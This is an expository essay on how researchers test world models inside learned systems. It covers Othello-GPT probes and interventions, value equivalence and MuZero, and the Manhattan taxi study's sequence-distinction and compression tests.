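# Testing the world models inside large learned systems: accuracy and usefulness

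## World models and the four kinds of test

A world model is the part of a learned system that represents the states of an environment and how they change. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data instead of hand-written rules, and today is usually a neural network. The environment can be a board game, a street network, a set of orbiting planets or the table in front of a robot arm. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting.

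Researchers care whether a system has a world model mostly because they want to know how it will handle situations unlike its training data. A system that has learned how its environment behaves might cope with a new situation, while one that has stored correlations might not. Both could perform well on familiar inputs, so good performance there doesn't distinguish them.

### A network that receives only moves

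The board game Othello illustrates the problem. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an opening in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Black plays E3, which turns the white disc on E4 black. White answers with D3, which turns the black disc on D4 white. Black now has five legal moves: C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6.

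*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network trained to output a legal next move in Othello from only the list of moves so far (such as "E3, D3"). Nobody gave it the rules or the colours, or told it which squares are neighbours. Unlike game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, it was not trained to win. What would show that it keeps track of the board?

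Part of the board state can be read almost directly from the input, since a square holds a disc if its name is already in the list of moves or if it is one of the four centre squares. The colours are harder to work out. D4 is white after "E3, D3" even though neither move names it, and later moves may flip it several more times. The network could therefore produce legal moves by working out the colours and applying the rule, or by relying on many correlations between move names. An output such as C4 doesn't show which method the network used, because either could produce it.

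Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, where players never place a disc. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions in the sequence to the list at each later position. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. It uses the activations at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and predicts the token with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the moves in the training games score higher, using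 only the sequences of moves and no description of the board.

### States, transitions and rollouts

The state of an environment is the set of facts that, together with the actions taken, determine what can happen next. In Othello, these are the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. The order of earlier moves doesn't matter, and different orders can lead to the same state. A transition is the change from one state to the next, or the probabilities of the possible changes. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next state given the current state and action. In Othello, once a move is chosen, one next state has probability 1 and all others have 0. When a robot pushes a cup, the state includes the cup's weight and its friction with the table. The camera shows neither, so the system has to infer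 them from what it has observed and done so far.

A policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation. A planner is a procedure that compares action sequences by their predicted results and picks one. Both can use a world model, but *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from it. The paper gives the example of a weather emulator, which can model its world without a planner.

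Planners usually need to look more than one step ahead. They do this with a rollout, a sequence of predictions in which each one becomes the input for the next. Mistakes therefore carry forward, so a model with a small one-step error (the error in predicting the next state from the true current state) can still produce a bad rollout. Suppose a model of Othello gets the whole next board right 99% of the time, with independent errors. Over a game of 60 moves, the chance that the whole rollout is correct is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

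A world model is faithful if it matches the environment's states and transitions at a stated level of detail. It is useful if the system does better on a stated task than a matched system without the model.

### Two families of world model

If Othello-GPT has a world model, it is an implicit one, meaning that it arose in a system trained for something else and researchers have to search for it. A learned simulator, by contrast, is a system trained to predict what an environment does next, usually given an action. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) set the modern pattern by splitting an agent into a large world model and a small controller, so the designers know where the model is. Ha and Schmidhuber first trained the world model to compress and predict the agent's surroundings, then trained the controller to use it in a task.

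Both literatures use the phrase "world model", but a definition from one can exclude the central example of the other. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from implicit models. Write w for the world, α(w) for the data it produces and f(α(w)) for the network's activations on that data. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g maps them to a simple summary of the world, φ(w), so that g(f(α(w))) ≈ φ(w). In Othello, φ(w) would be the colours on the board. The definition covers only states, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. They point out that the network Ha and Schmidhuber called a world model need not contain one in this sense.

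Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), by contrast, define a world model in *From Generation to Simulation* as a mapping from a state and an action to a distribution over next states. Their survey excludes papers on how language models encode information, even those that use the term "world model", so it would not cover a representation of the board inside a model trained to predict the next move in a game.

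Builders of simulators also disagree about how to judge a world model. Chu and colleagues observe that a vision researcher may go by how good its generated frames look, and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves task performance, so two papers can both report strong progress without being comparable. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes the underlying split as between models for understanding the present situation and models for predicting future ones. The two kinds fail in different ways, so a model can infer everything a decision needs and still render ugly pictures, while a video generator can lose track of an object that has gone out of view, even if its footage is striking.

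The public argument about language models has some of the same trouble. Mitchell describes it in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that next-word training produces a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world, while researchers such as Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati reject that view. Mitchell then borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who ranks models by the questions they can answer. For the solar system, a lookup table can only repeat stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Finding out how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier requires a gravitational simulator. People who disagree about whether a language model contains a world model may therefore both be right, if one means a map and the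 other means a simulator.

The families also overlap. Zhu points out that a next-token predictor can train on records that alternate observations with actions. The same network then works as a policy when it predicts an action and as a learned simulator when it predicts an observation.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) suggest studying the separate capacities through which a network represents its environment and uses those representations, instead of asking whether or not it has a world model. Separating the tests as well makes these capacities easier to study.

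### What each test asks

Kenneth Li, who helped make Othello-GPT, explains the logic with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window can hear a host and a friend call out their Othello moves but cannot see the board. After many visits from the friend, the crow starts calling out its own moves, almost all of them legal. One day the host finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the last game. During the next game, the friend distracts the crow and rearranges the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

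Listening to the crow's moves is a prediction test, which checks whether the outputs fit the environment. For the network, a researcher supplies games that were not in the training data and checks the predicted moves against the rules. For a learned simulator, the researcher compares the predicted next state or video frame with what really happened, over one step or over a rollout.

Finding the seeds corresponds to training a probe, a small predictor that reads a chosen fact from the network's activations. The researcher runs the network on many games, records the activations, and uses an ordinary Othello program to compute the true board at each point. The probe learns to output "black", "white" or "empty" for a square such as D4. The researcher then scores it on fresh games to test whether the state can be read from the activations.

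Moving the seeds is an intervention, a deliberate change to a model's activations or to the conditions it is given, made to see the effect. After "E3, D3", the researcher could alter the activations so that the probe reads D4 as black instead of white, without changing the list of moves. On the altered board, C4 is no longer legal, and D2 and D6 become legal. If the network's predictions change in the same way, it uses that part of its board.

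A task test measures whether the model helps a system do a task. The parable doesn't include one, although Li remarks that the crow may have no idea what makes a good move. One could run a planner that tries to win, with and without the network, and compare the results. This is normally a closed-loop test, in which the system carries out its chosen actions and their results affect what comes next. An open-loop test only scores predictions.

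Tests of learned simulators fall into much the same categories. *RolloutFaith* (2026) lists existing tests that check what information a simulator encodes, whether its outputs stay consistent when something passes out of view, whether its predicted states show the commanded action being carried out, or whether changes have the same effect in predicted trajectories as in real ones.

### Why passing one test guarantees no other

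Passing one test may well make passing the next more likely, but it doesn't guarantee it. Othello is simple enough that counterexamples are easy to build by hand.

A table listing the legal replies to every possible sequence of moves in a board game would be impractically large, but it would predict perfectly without representing the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use the same example with tic-tac-toe, where such a table is practical, and think it unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Passing one prediction test also doesn't guarantee passing another. Chu and colleagues note that a simulator's rollouts can be coherent but unaffected by the action, or respond to the action but break the environment's rules.

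A probe may also recover a board that the model does not use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine activations split into two parts, with the world model in one part and the later layers reading only the other. A probe could then recover the board, but changing the board would not affect the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no evidence that the pond represents the word.

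In the reverse case, a network uses its board and still predicts badly. It might track the colour of every square but ignore diagonals when it works out legal moves. After "E3, D3" it would miss C2 and C6, which are legal only along diagonals, so it would do poorly on the prediction test. Yet if a researcher changed D4 to black in its activations, C4 would drop out of its predictions and D2 and D6 would appear, as they should. A prediction failure therefore does not prove that the network lacks a board. Millière and Buckner make the general point that performance errors do not always show a lack of the underlying competence.

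None of these three tests shows whether the model helps with a task. A network can track the board perfectly, use what it tracks, and name every legal move, yet still have no information about which of those moves wins. Zhu gives a more extreme example from learned simulators that predict their own internal summary of the environment. If that summary is the same constant whatever happens, the simulator always predicts it perfectly, but its predictions are useless for choosing an action.

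Success at the task also does not show that the model is right about the environment. No move can trap a disc in a corner, because there is no square beyond it. A model that kept track of the four corners and got the other 60 squares wrong could therefore help a planner beat weak opponents. It would fail a prediction test on the full board, and a probe would find most of the colours missing. For some planners, the model only needs to agree with the environment on the expected values they use, a standard researchers call value equivalence.

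## Deciding what the model must get right for its purpose

An Othello model's purpose determines whether tracking only the corners is good enough. Before running any test, an evaluator has to specify that purpose, which states matter for it, and how much error is tolerable.

The philosopher Wendy Parker develops this view in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She calls a model adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a given way and in given circumstances are very likely to achieve that purpose. One of her examples is a storm-surge model for the US coast, whose purpose is to predict whether the sea at particular places will rise above set danger levels within 48 hours. For that purpose, an error of 20 centimetres is harmless on a calm day but serious when the water is just below the danger level. An accurate model can also be inadequate on this view, for instance if its equations are too complex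 to give its users the explanation they wanted.

The relevant states depend on the questions the model must answer and how far ahead those questions reach. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, uses the term "task closure" for the smallest set of coordinates that suffices to answer a chosen family of questions up to a chosen time. These coordinates may differ from what the sensors record. For example, each measurement of a sine wave is one number, but predicting the next measurement takes two numbers, because the wave passes the same height on the way up and on the way down.

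Requiring each component of a model to stay within, say, 5% of the observed values can rule out a model that is good enough for its purpose. Large errors in two components can cancel out, and Parker points out that such errors then don't count against the model for that purpose. A limit on the error in the final answer avoids this problem, unless the purpose includes getting the answer for the right reasons.

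In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask builders of robot world models to declare a "decision contract" that names the tasks, the kinds of policy, the available actions, the time horizon and the intended use. They argue that no single score can rank world models independently of use. They also want evaluators to fix pass marks in advance so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.

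### Five purposes

Suppose a system has learned a model of a robot arm that moves cups around a table. Here is what five users would need from it.

| Purpose | What the model must get right | What it can get wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed task, such as putting any cup on a tray | Which available action has the best expected result | The cups' colours, and anything else that doesn't affect the choice |
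| Many future tasks | Every state and transition that one of those tasks might depend on | Details that none of them depends on |
| Simulation for testing other systems | How well each tested policy does, and when it fails | Details that affect neither the policies nor their results |
| Discovery of laws | The factors that produce the outcome, and how they combine | Incidental detail |
| Human inspection of the system | The link between the model's internal states and facts that a person can name | The table itself |

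Colour moves from the right-hand column to the middle one as soon as somebody asks for the red cup.

Using a world model to test other systems is demanding because the policies under test may do things that the training data never contained. Yu and colleagues propose running the same policies in the model and in reality to check that the model ranks them correctly and predicts their success rates. In a safety test, some mistakes are worse than others. If a simulated gripper catches a cup that the real one would drop, the engineers will miss a failure that the test was meant to find.

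Somebody looking for laws can't accept errors that cancel each other out. Parker describes a purpose of this kind, which is to predict correctly by taking account of the main factors that determine the outcome. A network could predict planets' positions very well without having learned anything like the law of gravity.

For the purpose in the last row, inspecting the system, the model can be wrong about where the cup is, provided that the inspector can read the model's states and the robot acts on them. The inspector wants to know where the model places the cup, especially if that is the wrong place.

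### State abstraction

State abstraction means dropping distinctions that don't matter. A function φ maps each state s to an abstract state φ(s), and all states with the same φ(s) are treated as one. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) explains that methods differ mainly in what they preserve.

Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, which are numbers it receives after its actions. The value of a state is the total reward the system can expect from there on. One of the strictest abstractions, bisimulation, merges two states only if they give the same immediate rewards and lead to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Looser abstractions preserve only the values of actions, or only which action is best.

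Walsh, Li and Littman show in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* that the loosest version is not enough for a planner, even though a planner only has to pick the best action. Their example is a small grid world with four variables: the agent's coordinates X and Y, a colour number, and a counter. Two of the actions are never worth taking. One raises the colour number and brings a penalty that grows with the number, and the other raises the counter and brings a fixed penalty.

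- To preserve the value of every action under the best policy, the abstraction must keep X, Y and the colour number, because the cost of a bad action depends on the colour.
- To preserve the best action and its value, it needs only X and Y.
- To preserve the best action alone, it needs only X.

A model that merges states whenever they share the same best action can still represent the optimal policy, but a planner using that model can end up with a worse one. The merged states can have different values, and the planner needs those values to calculate which action is best. If the model merges only states that share both the best action and its value, planning is guaranteed to be optimal.

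### Value equivalence

State abstraction merges states. A related idea keeps the states and asks how wrong the transitions between them may be. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that planners of this kind perform, the Bellman update:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ], where A ∼ π(· | s) and S′ ∼ p(· | s, A)

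Here s is the current state, and the policy π chooses action a in s with probability π(a | s). A is the action drawn from those probabilities, and S′ is the next state, drawn from the environment's transition probabilities p(· | s, A). The immediate reward is r(s, A), and the discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. The function v assigns a number to every state, usually the planner's current estimate of its value, and E is the average over the possible draws of A and S′. The operator T_π turns v into a new function that accounts for one more step. Applying T_π repeatedly to any starting v converges to v_π, the policy's true value function.

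A learned model supplies its own rewards r̃ and transition probabilities p̃. Putting them into the same formula gives the model's operator, T̃_π. Now choose a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to Π and 𝒱 if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Nothing in this definition requires p̃ to equal p.

For example, an agent may have to choose between two actions, with no immediate reward and no discounting (γ = 1). Action A leads with equal chance to state X, worth 10, or state Y, worth 0, so its true value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Action B is worth 6. A model predicts that A always leads to a third state, Z, worth 5. Every transition it predicts for A is wrong, but it still gives A the correct value of 5, so a planner using the model correctly chooses B.

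Then Y becomes worth 8. A's true value is now ½ × 10 + ½ × 8 = 9, so it is the better action. The model still values A at 5 because it never predicts Y, so the planner still chooses B. The environment's transitions haven't changed, so a model that had them right would have needed only Y's new value.

The same example shows how adding functions to 𝒱 rules out wrong models. A model predicts X, Y and Z after action A with probabilities x, y and z, which add up to 1. Under the original values, it must satisfy 10x + 5z = 5, so x = y. Infinitely many models meet this condition, including the true one (½, ½, 0) and the one that always predicts Z (0, 0, 1). Under the new values, a model must also satisfy 10x + 8y + 5z = 9. Together with x = y, this forces z = 0, leaving only the true model.

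Grimm and colleagues proved in general that adding policies to Π or functions to 𝒱 never allows another model to pass. If all policies and all functions are included, only a model that describes the environment perfectly can pass.

### Why several wrong models can all plan optimally

Requiring agreement on all functions is too strict, because most functions are not the value of any policy in the environment. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the authors apply the Bellman operator k times instead of once and let k grow without limit. The result then approaches v_π whatever function it started from, so there is no longer any need to choose 𝒱. A model is proper value equivalent with respect to Π if

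ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π,

where ṽ_π is the value function of π calculated in the model.

Many models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy. In the example, suppose the agent has no more choices to make after reaching X, Y or Z, and these states are worth 10, 0 and 5. Every model with x = y then gives every policy its true value. The function that eliminated the wrong models among these gave Y a value of 8. It no longer counts, because Y is worth 0 under every policy in the original environment.

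Such models are safe to plan with because a planner looks for the policy with the highest value. If every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Grimm and colleagues proved this, and showed that it is enough for Π to contain all deterministic policies, those that always take the same action in a given state. In their example from Four Rooms, a grid of rooms joined by doorways, one model contains many diagonal moves that are impossible in the environment, yet the errors balance out and every policy still has the correct value. A model may likewise treat the background of an image in any way if no value depends on it.

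Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may underestimate its value, and the planner will then choose a worse policy.

### MuZero

The best-known system in this style is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. Its predecessor AlphaZero used the rules of the game to look ahead, but MuZero has to learn a model to use in their place, and it learns only what its planner needs.

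MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns the observations so far, such as a board position or recent screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second predicts the next hidden state and the reward from a hidden state and a possible action. The third predicts a hidden state's value and a policy, meaning the probability of choosing each action there. To pick a real action, MuZero runs a tree search, which tries out many action sequences in the model and uses most of its computation on the promising ones.

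During training, MuZero starts from a recorded position and runs the model forward for five steps along the actions it actually took. It then adjusts all three parts together to bring the predicted rewards closer to the real rewards, the predicted values closer to the later results, and the predicted policies closer to the choices the search recommended. No part of the training compares the hidden state with the real board or screen. MuZero therefore belongs in the first row of the table above, and a physicist or an inspector can't assume that its hidden states mean anything to a human.

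MuZero worked very well for its purpose. It slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games it set new records for mean and median score. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero's search, which uses the learned model, with AlphaZero's, which uses a perfect one, at different search times. MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero even with 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. Longer searches helped much less on Atari, where the gains levelled off at around 100 simulated sequences per move.

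Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing a simplified version of MuZero's training error also reduces the error in proper value equivalence. But this holds only for the policy MuZero is currently following, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for every deterministic policy.

### What happens with unfamiliar policies

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a given state and sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave.

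Even for the policy used to collect the training data, the predictions were nearly perfect only over short horizons, and the errors grew with each further step. The researchers then tried every possible action sequence of a fixed length (eight steps in Cart Pole, four in the other two environments). The less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the less accurately the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the policies the same agent followed later. This is a serious problem for planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

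He and colleagues tested the effect on planning by removing the two aids that normally help MuZero's search. They replaced the value predictions at the end of each simulated sequence with random play inside the model, and the learned policy with one that treats all actions as equally likely. This "free search" worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much worse than the same search with the true environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

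When He and colleagues gave the learned policy back to the search, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was much smaller than when planning with the true environment. In Breakout, planning did no better than the policy alone. The learned policy seems to save time and keep the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. They speculate that the model contributes more to MuZero's success by helping it represent values and policies well than by finding new policies.

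I wouldn't read this as a contradiction of the Go result, in which the search kept both aids and the game was different.

### Is a task-specific model good enough?

The main argument for accepting a model that is accurate only where its purpose requires is that no learned system can represent everything, so each irrelevant detail takes up room that the task could have used. Grimm and colleagues (2020) tested this by restricting the size of their models. They trained some models to fit the observed transitions as closely as possible and others for value equivalence, then planned with each. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies in Four Rooms, Cart Pole and a simple catching game, and their advantage was especially clear when size was most restricted. They also proved that the best-fitting model of a given size can get the values wrong even when another model of the same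 size gets them exactly right.

Generality also makes training harder. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Someone who needs a robot for one job may have no reason to train such a general agent. *World Action Planner* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing planning with imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's actions. Imitation works better when there are few tasks and many states, while a reusable model becomes worthwhile once there are many tasks.

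But purposes change, as they did when Y became worth 8. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) argues for learning how the environment behaves separately from any goal, so that when the goal changes, the designer can replace the reward function and keep the model. Zhu likewise wants general-purpose agents to acquire reusable knowledge of objects and physics instead of a new model for every task. The reusable model wins in the theoretical comparison in *World Action Planner*, but the proof depends on the planner being able to score the result of any new task. Without that ability, even an exact prediction of where a cup will land is of little use, because the planner can't check it against what the user wanted.

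A model's purpose can change even when the rewards stay the same. In *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023) describe an environment with one state and two actions, a and b, both worth 0 on average. Always choosing a gives a steady return, while always choosing b gives a total anywhere from −2 to 2. A model in which b also gives exactly 0 is proper value equivalent, and it does no harm to a user who cares only about the average. A cautious user should choose a, but the model shows no difference between the two actions. Kastner and colleagues proved that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for aims that depend on the average alone.

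A world model can be trained for several tasks without having to model everything. Vakalis built an environment in which the relevant state consisted of four quantities, and trained a world model that also had to reconstruct images dominated by an irrelevant distraction. When the model had a single value to predict, a probe recovered the relevant state with an R² of only 0.10, where 1 is perfect. With all four quantities as targets, the R² was 0.765. Training on one, two, three or four independent combinations of the quantities made the same number of combinations recoverable, including when the targets were values. So a designer who can guess the range of future tasks could train on several of their values at once. However, Vakalis's experiment used a deliberately simple, linear set of targets, and this approach can't help with a task that nobody thought of.

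## Testing predictions against the environment's rules

An evaluator who knows the rules of an environment can check a model's predictions without looking inside the model. They first set aside sequences that the model won't see in training. At each position in these sequences, the model receives the true sequence so far, and the evaluator checks whether its top-ranked next token is legal. The share of legal predictions is the model's score on the next-token test. The evaluator then compares this score with trivial baselines, because a guess may often be legal by luck. Finally, the evaluator tests longer continuations, because an error about the state may not lead to an illegal prediction until several moves later.

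The choice of baseline can make a large difference. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models that give directions through Manhattan. An untrained network scored 3% on the next-token test, but picking one of the eight compass directions at random would be right about 27% of the time, because an average intersection in their street network has 2.15 streets leading out of it.

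### When next-token prediction recovers the rules

Vafa and colleagues study environments that can be modeled as a deterministic finite automaton, as Othello can. The automaton has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of tokens, a start state, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and token. An illegal token leads to a reject state with no way out. A sequence is valid if it never reaches the reject state.

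Let Lᵂ(q) be the set of continuations that are valid from state q. Let Lᵐ(s) be the set of continuations that a model m accepts after a sequence s, meaning that it gives each of their tokens a probability above zero. The model recovers the automaton if

Lᵐ(s) = Lᵂ(q) for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

Vafa and colleagues proved that this holds if and only if the model's next-token predictions are exact, meaning that after every valid sequence, the model gives positive probability to every legal token and zero to every illegal one. If the predictions are exact, the model matches the rules on every continuation, because a continuation is valid if each of its tokens is legal when it comes up. Conversely, a model that matches the rules on every continuation also matches them on every token, because a single token is a continuation of length one.

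Exact prediction is a much stronger condition than a perfect score on the next-token test, which checks only the top-ranked token on a sample of sequences. A model that always puts all its probability on one legal move would score 100%, even though it gives every other legal move zero probability. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if the move it selects is always legal. They argue that soundness is the most one can hope for. Theoretical results show that a learner can't in general recover the complete set of valid sequences from examples alone, even for finite automata, but can achieve soundness under reasonable assumptions.

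### Cumulative Connect-4

A model's predictions can also be nearly exact when the model is nowhere near recovering the rules. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Each move is a column number from 1 to 7, and it is legal if that column has room. The state is the number of discs in each column.

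A model that gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far, carries no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ states. In 1,000⁷ of them, no column is full and all seven moves are legal. The model's prediction is therefore exactly right in (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states. With the six rows of an ordinary Connect-4 set, the share would be 34%.

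However, most pairs of boards allow the same next moves and differ only in which later moves they allow. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two boards where the shortest continuation that is legal on one but not the other is four moves long. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal on both.

### Comparing whole continuations

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, suggests a better test. It implies that for any two different states of an automaton without redundant states, some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. The Myhill-Nerode boundary between states q₁ and q₂ is the set of continuations that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, and that become valid from both when the last token is removed.

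A grid with two columns and three rows is small enough to work through by hand. After the moves 1, 2, 2, column 1 has room for two more discs and column 2 has room for one. After 1, 1, 2, column 1 has room for one more and column 2 has room for two. Both columns are open in both states, so the legal next moves are the same. The boundary from the first state to the second is {11, 121, 211}. The last move in each of these continuations is its second move in column 1, which only the first state has room for.

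A model has a boundary of its own, the shortest continuations that it accepts after a sequence s₁ but not after a sequence s₂. Write Bᵂ for the true boundary and Bᵐ for the model's, and let A \ B mean everything in A that is not in B. Vafa and colleagues compare the two boundaries with two ratios:

Recall = | Bᵂ(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Lᵐ(s₁) \ Lᵐ(s₂)) | / | Bᵂ(q₁, q₂) |

Precision = | Bᵐ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (Lᵂ(q₁) \ Lᵂ(q₂)) | / | Bᵐ(s₁, s₂) |

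Recall is the share of the true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Suppose a model of the small grid makes no mistakes after 1, 2, 2. After 1, 1, 2, it correctly rejects 11 but wrongly rejects 12 and wrongly accepts 211. Because it rejects 12, it also rejects 121. It therefore reproduces two of the three true differences, 11 and 121, so its recall is 2/3. Its own boundary is {11, 12}, but 12 is legal in both states, so only 11 is a real difference and the model's precision is 1/2.

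Two tests use these ratios. The *sequence distinction* test uses sequences that lead to different states and reports both precision and recall. The *sequence compression* test uses two different sequences that lead to the same state, so every continuation should be valid after both or after neither. The true boundary is therefore empty, which leaves recall undefined. A model's precision is 1 if its own boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

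The model with seven equal probabilities accepts every continuation after every sequence. The distinction test correctly gives it a recall of 0 for every pair of states, but it would get a perfect compression score because it never treats two sequences differently. A compression score therefore means little without a distinction score.

A neural network gives almost every token at least a tiny probability, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold, ε, and accept only tokens with a higher probability. Vafa and colleagues mostly used 0.01. Because there are too many continuations to check them all, their compression test sampled 30 from the model after one sequence and checked every token in them after the other sequence. The pair fails if even one token is below the threshold.

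### The Manhattan taxi study

The main application uses a Manhattan street network with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 and wrote each route as a sequence of the origin, the destination, compass directions, and an end token. Each state combines the current intersection and the destination, which makes about 21 million states.

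The researchers built three training sets. The first contained the shortest route for each ride (2.9 million sequences). The second contained the shortest routes under 50 different patterns of artificial traffic (31 million). The third used random walks through the network instead of real rides (91 million). They trained transformers from scratch on each set and kept the better of two sizes, which had 89 million parameters for the first set and 1.5 billion for the other two. No origin-destination pair appeared in both the training and the test data.

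Between 96% and 99% of the routes the models planned were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. The table compares the models' scores on the older tests with their scores on the new ones. The state probe reads the current intersection from the network's activations.

| Training routes | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
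| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three trained models score the same on the next-token test and nearly the same on the probe. The random-walk model scores much higher than the other two on the new tests, yet it still treats two routes to the same state differently half the time. The next-token test did not reveal this failure because it checks only one token ahead. When Vafa and colleagues limited the compression test to single-token continuations, the random-walk model scored 100%.

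The shortest-path model's low distinction recall may come partly from what it learned about taxi routes, and not only from mistakes about the streets. A shortest route never doubles back, so a model trained on such routes will probably learn to give almost no probability to a legal turn that makes the trip longer. The metric then counts that turn as rejected.

#### Reconstructed maps

Vafa and colleagues drew maps from the models' routes to see what kind of city those routes imply. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs and had each model generate a route for every pair. Their algorithm starts with the true intersections and no streets. It follows each route and adds the real street wherever the turn is legal. When a turn is illegal, it adds a false street in the stated direction, choosing the one that lets the route continue longest. In the main version, a street can be at most half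 a mile long, and at most four can leave an intersection.

The map for the random-walk model contains streets labelled northwest that head east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional errors in an otherwise correct model could produce such a map, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed some directions at random, matching the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors are not scattered at random.

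#### Detours

The detour test is closer to what a driver would care about. The model generates a route one direction at a time, and at each step the evaluator has a fixed probability of replacing the model's choice with another legal direction. The replacement is chosen at random or, in an "adversarial" detour, is the legal direction the model ranks lowest. The evaluator always keeps the destination reachable. The model passes if it completes any valid route, so it doesn't lose points for neglecting roundabout streets.

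With a 1% chance of a random detour at each step, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 moves, so only around a third of routes would contain a detour. A single detour seems to have been enough to make the route invalid in most cases. With a 10% chance, only 8% of the model's routes were valid. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes with a 50% chance of a detour at each step, and 74% with a 75% chance. When the detours at that 75% level were adversarial instead of random, 51% of its routes were valid.

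The shortest-path model is good enough for a user who wants the shortest route on open streets, but it wouldn't be if roadworks closed some of them. The user couldn't predict this from the model's next-token score or the validity of its ordinary routes.

### What a failed compression test means

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann and colleagues disagree, having examined the same model's activations. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, including the 94 that failed, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after each route. The failures came later, while the model was producing or scoring the continuations.

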